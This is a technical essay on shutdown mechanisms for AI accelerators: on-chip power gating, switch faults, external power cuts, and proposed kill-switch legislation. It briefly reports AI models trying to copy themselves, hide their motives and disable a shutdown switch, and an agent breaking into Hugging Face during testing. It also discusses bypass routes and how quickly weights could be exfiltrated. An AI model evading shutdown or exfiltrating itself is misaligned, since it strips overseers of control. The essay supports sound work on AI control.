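With two switches in series on each path, either one could cut the current. If 1 per cent of the switches in each layer stuck closed at random, only 0.01 per cent of the paths would have both switches stuck. In the example chip, this would leave 100 paths of 16 Ω each, with a combined resistance of 160,000 µΩ. Even at 30 per cent load, the rail would fall to about 0.01 V.

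This benefit depends on keeping the paths separate. If a shared grid of wires connected the two layers, current could enter through any stuck switch in the upper layer and leave through any stuck switch in the lower one. The layers' resistances would only add, giving 1,600 µΩ, and the rail would stay at about 0.46 V at 30 per cent load. Two layers connected by a shared grid would still protect against a fault that affected only one of them.

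The layers also need separate enable signals and preferably separate controllers. If both layers shared one controller and it failed to send the command to open, both would stay closed.

The main drawback is that the working current passes through twice as much resistance. In the example chip, the voltage loss would double from 10 to 20 mV, and the wasted power from 12.5 to 25 W. By the earlier estimate based on Intel's processors, this would slow the chip by about 1.2 to 2 per cent. To return to a 10 mV loss, the designer would have to double the width of both layers, so the switches would take up four times their original area. In Xue and Huang's layout, the switches for the matrix and vector units would then take up about 3.2 per cent of the chip instead of 0.8.

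### Finding switches that have stuck closed

Chipmakers have less reason to look for power switches stuck closed, which only waste energy, than for switches stuck open, which can slow the chip. Tenentes, Rossi and colleagues report in *Leakage Current Analysis for Diagnosis of Bridge Defects in Power-Gating Designs* (2017) that existing tests mostly look for switches stuck open. Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Built-in self test design of power switch with clock-gated charge/discharge transistor* (2014) that most designs at the time did not test power switches for manufacturing defects.

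Tenentes and colleagues simulated nine circuits with a single power switch stuck closed. The fault did not affect how the circuits worked, but it raised their standby current by a factor of about 2,700 to 90,000. An unintended connection, or bridge, between the permanent supply and the switched rail had a similar effect. Bridges are a realistic risk because the two sets of wires often run side by side.

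Mu and colleagues report that a switch stuck closed is easy to detect by measuring current in sleep mode. This may be harder on a large accelerator. The circuits that Tenentes and colleagues simulated had at most about 158,000 gates and normally leaked only nanoamperes. The example chip has an expected leakage of 25 A, and one stuck switch would add at most 0.1 A, which a small change in temperature could hide. A tester could still notice 10,000 stuck switches, because they would let through hundreds of amperes.

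Other methods check the switches in smaller groups or measure the voltage directly. *Efficient testing and diagnosis of faulty power switches in SOCs* describes a circuit that tests whether switches turn on and off and can identify a failing segment. *Delay Test for Diagnosis of Power Switches*, by Khursheed, Shi and colleagues, describes a method that includes opening every power switch, connecting the switched rail to ground through a small transistor and checking that the rail's voltage falls. Tenentes and colleagues propose a sensor on the die that responds to the switched rail's voltage. In their simulations it diagnosed more than 94.5 per cent of defects correctly, and it took up 0.3 per cent of the largest circuit's area.

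They suggest that chipmakers could use the results to sort chips by how well they save power, as they already do by speed. This would be a mistake for an off-switch if it meant selling chips with leaky switches to customers who cared little about standby power. An authority would need every chip to meet a pass mark.

### What ageing does to the switches

The most common form of ageing makes power switches worse at conducting but better at cutting the supply. While a P-channel transistor is on, the voltage needed to turn it on gradually rises. In *Reliable Power Gating with NBTI Aging Benefits*, Rossi, Tenentes and colleagues simulated this effect in a 32 nm process and found that leakage through switches that were off fell by more than 80 per cent over ten years.

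Their measurements on a real 65 nm chip showed a much smaller change, a fall of 5.4 to 8.9 per cent after 526 hours. The raw readings hardly changed, and the fall appeared only after the researchers corrected for a temperature rise of 2 °C. They also say their meter was less precise than they wanted. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Ageing can also create new leakage if the thin insulation between a transistor's control input and the rest of the transistor breaks down and leaves a permanent conducting path. In *Impacts of gate-oxide breakdown on power-gated SRAM* (2011), Yang, Hwang and Chuang simulated this breakdown in the power switches of on-chip memory and found that it could seriously harm the memory's stability and speed. When a P-channel switch is off, its control input is at the supply voltage, so a breakdown between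 that input and the switched rail could also feed current into a block that should have none.

Splitting one large switch into many small ones does not reduce the risk of breakdown, because the risk depends on the switches' total area. Yang and colleagues recommend thicker insulation in part of each switch. One broken switch would matter little in the example chip, but the greater concern is that millions of identical switches with the same history might wear out at about the same time.

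### What everyday use does and does not test

An energy-saving chip may open and close its power switches thousands of times a second. This gives it many more chances to detect a fault than a valve that sits still for years, but it needs a sensor to do so. Mu and colleagues point out that the acknowledgement at the end of a chain of switches shows only that the command arrived, not whether any switch opened. Switches on side branches may not contribute to the acknowledgement at all.

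Using power gating to save energy also doesn't test the hardest parts of an emergency stop. It opens switches on idle blocks, usually one block at a time, while an off-switch may have to stop the whole chip at full load. It doesn't involve checking the signature on a shutdown order, and it doesn't show that the latch can keep a block off when software tries to wake it. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve that closes in every routine test but cannot close against the high pressure of a real emergency.

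An authority could require regular full tests, with a signed order sent to a busy chip. Makers of motor drives have a similar rule for an emergency stop built into their products. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Requirements for the operation of the STO safety sub-function* tells owners to operate it with the supply voltage applied, at least once a year for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and every three months for SIL 3. For an accelerator, four 15-minute tests a year would take up about 0.01 per cent of its time. The operator would have to schedule them just after a checkpoint, or each test could lose hours of training progress.

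Operators could also learn from real shutdowns. Hauge and colleagues recommend recording how safety equipment performs during planned and unplanned stops, but warn that these stops may not use every part of the system. Some parts cannot be fully tested because the test would use them up. HSE gives the example of canisters that put out explosions. A fuse that permanently disables a chip has the same limitation, so a manufacturer could test only a sample and infer that the rest would work.

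### From one chip to 100,000

Suppose each of 100,000 chips has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ignoring a shutdown order. On average, 10 chips would keep running, and the number would usually be between 4 and 17. Ten of the TPU-like chips would need about 70 years for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the shutdown would effectively end such a run. Each chip could still run an existing AI model small enough to fit in its memory, perhaps one with about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each.

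Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a firmware error keeps every chip running despite the order. This common-cause failure raises the average number still running from 10 to about 110. That average is misleading because the usual number is still about 10, while in the rare case of a firmware error it is all 100,000. More reliable switches would reduce the usual number but would not prevent the firmware error.

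Hauge and colleagues treat random hardware faults as independent of one another, and systematic faults as the usual source of common-cause failures. Systematic faults include software errors, incorrect installation and a safety device left in override after maintenance. They warn that manufacturers often leave such faults out of their predictions, so claimed failure rates can be ten or more times lower than those seen in operation. An accelerator maker's failure rate for its power switches would deserve the same scepticism if it covered only broken transistors.

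Adding a backup controller helps only to the extent that the two controllers fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and a tenth of the failures affect both. The chance that both fail is then about

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.000101

or about 1 in 10,000. If their failures were fully independent, it would be 1 in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from what the controllers share, such as a common piece of code or a misunderstanding in the specification.

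### Safe torque off in motor drives

Motor drives offer the closest established example of an electronic off-switch with a safety rating. A drive uses power transistors to turn a direct-current supply into pulses that make a motor rotate. Safe torque off (STO) blocks the signals that make the transistors produce these pulses, so the motor coasts to a stop. According to SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept*, STO replaces a mechanical switch that would disconnect the drive from its supply.

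Safe torque off (STO) uses two channels to block the pulses. In the drives that ABB's *Safe torque off function* covers, diagnostics compare the channels and stop the drive if they differ. ABB rates the function at SIL 3, with about 2.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 40,000 years. Its probability of failure on demand is between 2.4 and 6.0 in 100,000, depending on how often it is tested. The larger figure is 6 per cent of the 1 in 1,000 that SIL 3 allows for a complete safety function. These ratings apply only if the owner uses both channels.

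Like power gating, STO leaves part of the equipment live. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that the drive's internal supply and the mains voltage remain present, and that disconnecting the mains requires a separate switch.

A motor needs a complex pattern of pulses to keep turning, so a transistor that is stuck on cannot run it, according to NORD, another drive maker. Schneider Electric warns that short-circuited transistors may still cause a limited movement. A chip, by contrast, needs a steady voltage, which power switches that are stuck on would keep supplying. Copying STO's two control channels would therefore not be enough to earn an accelerator's power switches a similar rating.

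The chip's clock is a better equivalent of the motor's pulses, because logic cannot compute without it. An off-switch could use separate circuits to stop the clock and open the power switches. Either circuit could then stop the chip if the other failed, whether because some switches stuck closed or because the clock kept running. This backup would not double the resistance in the supply. The circuits would have to be separate enough that one firmware error could not disable both.

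STO also stops the motor when its control signal disappears. A P-channel power switch, however, conducts when its control input is at zero volts, so it might turn on if the power controller lost its own supply while the main supply stayed on. The designer of an off-switch would have to add a circuit that kept the power switch off in this case.

### Confirming the shutdown from outside

Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions officials need to answer when they order a shutdown. A chip's own report proves little unless it includes a reading of the switched rail's voltage that the firmware cannot falsify. The SALT demonstrator chip senses this voltage as it wakes and closes its main switches only when the rail reaches about 90 per cent of the target (Idgunji, 2007, *Case Study of a Low Power MTCMOS based ARM926 SoC*). An off-switch could use a similar sensor to check that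 the voltage had fallen close to zero.

A power meter outside the chip provides further evidence, which the chip's firmware cannot alter. The table shows how much the example chip's gated circuits would draw at 0.8 V, estimated from the leakage figures given earlier. The two cases with stuck switches assume that the clock has stopped.

| State of the gated circuits | Power drawn |
|---|---|
| Busy | 1,000 W |
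| Clock stopped, all switches closed | 400 W |
| 1% of switches stuck closed | Up to about 270 W |
| Sleep mode | About 150–175 W |
| 0.1% of switches stuck closed | Up to about 80 W |
| All switches open | 20 W |

After a successful cut, the circuits without power switches may still use up to a third of a busy chip's power, so an inspector could not expect a reading near zero. A better check would be to compare each chip's power reading after a real order with one recorded during a successful test.

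A fault that leaves the whole chip powered should be easy to detect this way, but a local fault could be missed. If one of the eight matrix units in a chip like Xue and Huang's stayed powered but idle, it would add only about 4 to 7 W to the chip's power draw. Voltage sensors in each section of the chip would help find such faults.

The meter also has to be close enough to the chips to detect a few that keep running. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators that each draw 1,000 W when busy and 120 to 330 W after a shutdown. Ten chips that kept running would add less than 0.1 per cent to the building's remaining load, which a meter where power enters the building would probably not detect. On a server with eight accelerators, one that kept running would raise the server's remaining load by at least a quarter.

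Batteries could also make a meter where power enters the building misleading, because they can keep chips running after the building stops drawing power for them. A meter between the batteries and the server would avoid this, unless the operator had secretly connected another supply. If its readings identified the few chips still running after the order, staff could disconnect those by hand.

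## Cutting power outside the chip, and who would give the order

An operator who knows which accelerators to stop can cut their power without a switch on the chip. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked several experts in September 2026 what an emergency stop for AI would involve. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but said that doing this worldwide would be almost impossible. A switch on the chip is therefore worth adding only where unplugging the cable would fail, take too long or shut down too much other equipment.

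### Four places to cut the supply

The table compares power switches on the die with four ways of cutting power outside it. The times in the first two rows come from the earlier estimates for the example chip. The other times are typical engineering values, not measurements on AI hardware.

| Where the cut happens | Time to act once the command arrives | Who normally controls it | What else stops | Stored energy that delays the stop |
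|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power switches on the die | About a microsecond | Whoever controls the enable signal | Nothing outside the gated blocks | Charge on the switched rail, for well under a microsecond |
| Board regulator | Several microseconds | The server's owner, through the board's firmware | Everything else on the same supply rail | Board capacitors, for microseconds |
| Server management controller | Seconds | The server's owner | The whole server, often with eight accelerators | Capacitors in the power supplies, for tens of milliseconds |
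| Rack supply | Up to a few seconds | The data centre's operator | Every server in the rack | Rack batteries, for minutes |
| Building breaker | Under a tenth of a second | The operator or the electricity company | The whole building, including cooling and networks | Batteries for minutes, then generators for a day or more |

A board regulator is nearly as fast as a power switch and adds no resistance inside the chip, but it cannot check a signature. It turns on or off in response to a voltage or a simple digital command, and anyone with physical access to the board can supply either.

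The server management controller can switch off a server in two ways. In an orderly shutdown, it signals the operating system to close its programs and stop. This can take minutes, and may never finish if the software has crashed or an intruder controls it. In a forced shutdown, the controller turns off the main output of the power supplies without waiting for the operating system. An emergency stop should use the forced method. A small standby supply keeps the controller running, so it can turn the server back on later. An intruder who has taken over the controller can do the same.

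An operator can cut the power by hand at the rack or the building. If the breaker has no remote control and somebody has locked it open, malware cannot close it. This is an advantage over every electronic method, including power gating, but it requires somebody on site who is willing to open the breaker.

### Batteries and generators

A data centre's backup supplies work just as well when a power cut is deliberate. If the stored energy is E and the equipment draws a power P, the equipment keeps running for

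t = E / P

A rack that draws 100 kW needs only 2 kJ to run for 20 ms, and capacitors can store that much. Running for three minutes takes 18 MJ, or 5 kWh, from batteries. A site with 100,000 accelerators at 1,000 W each draws 100 MW for the chips alone, so running them for five minutes on batteries takes about 8.3 MWh. Diesel generators usually start within a minute and can run as long as they have fuel.

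Opening the breaker on the electricity company's side may therefore leave the chips running for a day. To stop them promptly, the operator has to cut the supply between the batteries and the servers, or open that breaker, disconnect the batteries and block the generators. Some data centres have an emergency power-off button, mainly for fires, that disconnects the computers and their backup batteries together. The button also cuts power to equipment unrelated to AI.

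Whether the delay matters depends on the danger. It is unlikely to decide the outcome of a training run that takes weeks. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 TPU-like chips would complete about 0.014 per cent of a run of 10²⁵ operations in five minutes on batteries, and 4 per cent in a day on generators.

Five minutes could matter a great deal if someone, or an AI agent, were copying a model's weights out of the building. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can send in 13 seconds. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB, which would take 27 minutes to send over the same link, or less than three minutes over one ten times as fast.

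The operator should therefore cut the network before, or together with, the power. Vermeer mentions cutting the network connection as an alternative to cutting the power, and this may be enough for a system that does harm only through the internet. If the shutdown order for an on-chip off-switch has to reach the accelerators over the same network, the operator must send it before cutting the link or have a separate management network to carry it.

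### How much else each cut would stop

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort off-switches by "intervention level", the part of an AI system's hardware, software or communications they act on. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out an order. An intervention owner may be neither the AI model's developer nor the technology's owner. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. An official could ask for one address or many to be blocked at the network level, and for one chip or a whole data centre to be disconnected at the infrastructure level.

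A chip-level switch is the most selective way to cut power, but how much this helps depends on where the work is running. Suppose a harmful model runs on 500 of a site's 100,000 accelerators, which are installed eight to a server and 72 to a rack.

| Where the operator cuts | Chips stopped if the 500 sit together | Chips stopped if the 500 are scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 500 | 500 |
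| Each affected server | 504 | About 3,900 |
| Each affected rack | 504 | About 30,000 |
| The building | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Operators usually place the chips of a large training job close together because the chips exchange so much data. Cutting power to whole servers or racks would therefore stop almost no other work, and on-chip power switches would hardly reduce the harm to other users. The switches would help much more against a model that runs as thousands of small copies across a shared cloud.

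In that second case, however, the operator first has to find the right chips. One accelerator may serve the harmful user and many others at the same time. The software that assigns work may also treat a stopped chip as a fault and restart the model on another. If the serving software is still trustworthy, using it to stop the model or block the harmful user's account would be more precise than any power cut.

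Feldgoise and colleagues also distinguish between a person misusing a model and an AI agent escaping control. If a malicious person is misusing a commercial model, the company could block their internet address or their access to the model, or disconnect chips. An AI agent that has escaped its test environment without the operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that would end the incident. By that standard, cutting power would be one of the last measures to use against a malicious user, but officials would consider it much earlier if software may have taken over the servers.

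### When the owner refuses or nobody can find the chips

Petrie's argument that a switch on the chip goes wherever the chip goes is sound for some designs and wrong for others.

If the owner cooperates and the chips are in a known data centre, staff can cut the power by any of the external methods. Power switches on the chip would be faster and more precise. They would also give some protection if malicious software controlled the server management controllers but could not release the chip's latch.

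If the owner refuses but the data centre is in the authority's territory, officials can get a court order, send police or have the electricity company disconnect the site. Disconnection alone may not work, because the owner may have generators or a private power station. A raid could take hours or days. A live "off" command to the chips would be faster, but the owner can block it by disconnecting them from the network. If the chips needed a new licence each day, refusing to renew it would stop them after 12 hours on average, which may be no faster than sending the police.

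Cutting power on the chip has a larger advantage abroad, where the authority has no police to send, and the largest when nobody knows where the chips are. In both cases the authority needs a deadman design, and Petrie's thousands of blocks are harder to bypass than power switches with a few shared control wires. His argument therefore supports expiring licences that are hard to remove, but not power gating in particular.

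Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute. With one signed message per chip, a million chips would need about 16,700 signatures a second, fewer than Petrie's half-day licences would need with 1,000 blocks on every chip. Reliability is the harder problem. A network that works 99.99 per cent of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and every failure longer than a minute would stop all the chips that depended on it.

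Finding hidden chips would make external power cuts useful again. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in both houses of the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, but not an off-switch.

### What no switch on a chip can reach

A power switch stops only the chip it is on, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on other hardware. That hardware includes chips sold before any rule required a switch, chips from makers outside the authority's reach, and ordinary computers. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 GB at two bytes per parameter and needs a large accelerator. If it is compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 20 GB and fits on a high-end gaming card.

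When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them, and no shutdown order can recall the copies. Theft would have the same effect on a smaller scale. Semafor reported in July 2026 that AI models had been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable a shutdown switch. If a model succeeded in copying itself, stopping the original chips would not stop the copy.

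An off-switch also cannot undo what an AI system has already done. Malicious code that the system has installed on other computers keeps running, and passwords it has stolen remain compromised. Officials would have to deal with these separately after the chips had stopped.

Many agents run on a user's computer but rely on a model in a company's data centre for every decision. If the company stops the model, all those agents stop making decisions, wherever they are, unless their software can switch to a different model. So as long as the most capable models run only in a few large data centres, the chips there are a useful place to intervene.

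For copies that have spread, Vermeer pointed Hall to much more speculative ideas, such as AI agents that would hunt down and disrupt a rogue system. He thinks local measures would have been enough for the incidents seen so far. Power gating suits that kind of incident, in which a known model runs on known machines and has no copies elsewhere.

### What the proposed laws would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. Congress in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

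The bill would cover AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at U.S. cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from running (inference, in the bill's wording)
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
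- shut the system down

None of these requires a mechanism in the chip. A company could comply by stopping its servers through ordinary software, and a power switch would be one way to carry out the last of the four. The bill places no duty on chipmakers. It would not cover smugglers, or a laboratory that used a dangerous model only internally.

The bill also directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider milder steps before a full shutdown. A company could slow a model, restrict one of its abilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. A hospital's assistant, for example, could keep working on an older model. But the older model needs accelerators too, so an order to cut power to every chip in the building would rule out that option.

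The department could issue a binding order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include cases with no damage yet, such as a system that hides its actions from a monitor, interferes with a lawful shutdown or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In an emergency, that delay would matter far more than whether power is cut by a switch that opens in a microsecond or a management controller that takes seconds.

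After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which is the record of what the system did. It would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had acted. A sudden power cut would erase any telemetry still in unprotected memory, so the operator would do better to copy logs continuously to a separate machine. The department could check compliance through telemetry, audits or on-site inspections, and the voltage and power readings described earlier could be part of the evidence.

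The text sets no failure rate or test interval for the shutdown capability, although the department could add them by rule. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company could therefore find that its off-switch had failed in an emergency, repair it in that time and owe no penalty for the defect. The industrial safety integrity levels described earlier are much stricter.

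Another gap in the bill is that it might not have applied to the incident that preceded it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing.

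In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed a separate bill, called the AI Emergency Button Act in Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul objected to regulating an entire industry in one day without hearings or debate, and Kennedy said Republican senators had no appetite to act.

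Feldgoise and colleagues list other recent proposals alongside Lieu's: S. 5417 in the Senate, a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean, and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. They describe the proposed switches by their effect: quickly interrupting an AI system or restricting what it is doing. This description could fit a mechanism in software, in a network or in a chip.

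### NVIDIA's objections and its own watchdog

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market under U.S. export rules. The following month, NVIDIA publicly argued against built-in switches and said its chips had none.

NVIDIA's main technical argument is that attackers could target a single control able to disable every chip, whereas good security uses several layers so that no one failure can shut a system down. The company adds that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a false shutdown could hurt people. It also objects that owners would have no say, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It says features such as remotely wiping a lost phone are different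 because the user chooses them.

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the U.S. government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages, but the government held keys that could decrypt them. According to NVIDIA, this created a central weakness that attackers could exploit, and it damaged users' trust.

The Clipper Chip's best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze showed in 1994, let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. Each message carried a field that let the government find the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was meant to prove the field genuine. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. A modern design would use signatures that nobody can guess in this way. But the case is a warning to the authority as well as to the chip's owner, because the mechanism lost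 users' trust and the people it was meant to control could still bypass it.

NVIDIA's strongest argument is the danger of a single point of failure, and its own mining limiter supports that argument. However, the key that signs NVIDIA's firmware already creates part of this danger. Owners currently have some protection because they decide when to install updates, but a remote shutdown command would remove that protection. Requiring several signatures would reduce the danger from a single key holder, but not from a flaw in the design.

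The argument about medical scanners and cars applies only if those products have the switch. A law could limit the switch to data-centre accelerators, and a designer could limit it further to large clusters. This would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because hospitals and airports may still use services that run in those data centres.

The two sides disagree most deeply about consent. A switch that needs the owner's agreement is useful against thieves and malfunctioning software, but not against an owner who is the source of the danger. Supporters of an authority-controlled switch have to accept that it works against the user's wishes and defend the limits on who may use it. They can at least answer the charge of secrecy with an open design, like the one Petrie and colleagues propose, and by letting buyers check sample chips against it.

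NVIDIA now sells a security platform that some news reports call a kill switch. The company announced it in September 2026, according to Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. One part, OpenShell, is software that runs agents in isolated environments and gives them no permissions by default. Another part, Sentry, monitors the agents from a BlueField-4, a separate processor for handling data traffic. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its boundary within milliseconds.

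Sentry therefore targets an agent, and Lacsina describes quarantining it, with no mention of opening power switches or disabling an accelerator. Sentry's separation from the agent's processor is useful for the same reason that a separate controller is useful for an off-switch. A few milliseconds is also fast enough to interrupt most theft of weights, since a 10-gigabit-per-second link can send only about 6 MB in 5 ms. But Sentry must first recognise that the agent has crossed a boundary.

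The product is consistent with NVIDIA's position on consent because a company installs it to control its own agents. It therefore gives an outside authority no power over a company that refuses to use it.

### Who should give the order

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that proposals for AI off-switches don't make clear who would use them, what they would stop or what would justify using them. Different holders of this power would probably make different mistakes.

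The company running the model usually knows the most about it and can act soonest, but Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use an off-switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies must decide in advance how they will respond. A written rule, such as stopping any model that disables its monitoring, would at least spare staff from arguing about the cost during an emergency.

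A government can take account of harm to people outside the company, but it may learn of the danger late and have little expertise. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give the order, but the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would still have to carry out the order itself. If it refused, the maximum penalty would be $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. For a company that earned $50 billion a year from its model, it would be only about 15 per cent of daily revenue. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, but a court case would take time.

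If the government could operate the switch directly, the company could not refuse an order to stop the chips. But its staff would also lose the chance to question a mistaken or abusive order before the chips stopped. A government might use such a switch against a company that had criticised it, or to threaten a foreign country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. The bill's indirect method is slower but makes these abuses harder.

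Legal limits can narrow the power without changing the hardware. Under the bill, an order must be proportionate to the incident, and the department must report each one to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The order stays in force while the department does so, and the request fails if the department does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Shutting down 100,000 accelerators by mistake for five days would waste about $8 million of hardware time at the rate assumed earlier, and would probably cost far more in lost services. Congress could instead make orders lapse after a few days unless a court renewed them, but a careful opponent might then only have to wait for the order to expire.

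No court has comparable authority between countries. China's questions about the H20 show how seriously an importing country may take a suspicion that a foreign government could turn off its chips. Shared control, in which several governments must agree on a shutdown, could make the switch more acceptable. But a country with a veto could use it to protect its own dangerous project as well as its hospitals. The exporting country would then have the least control over the foreign state projects that an off-switch on the chip was meant to stop.
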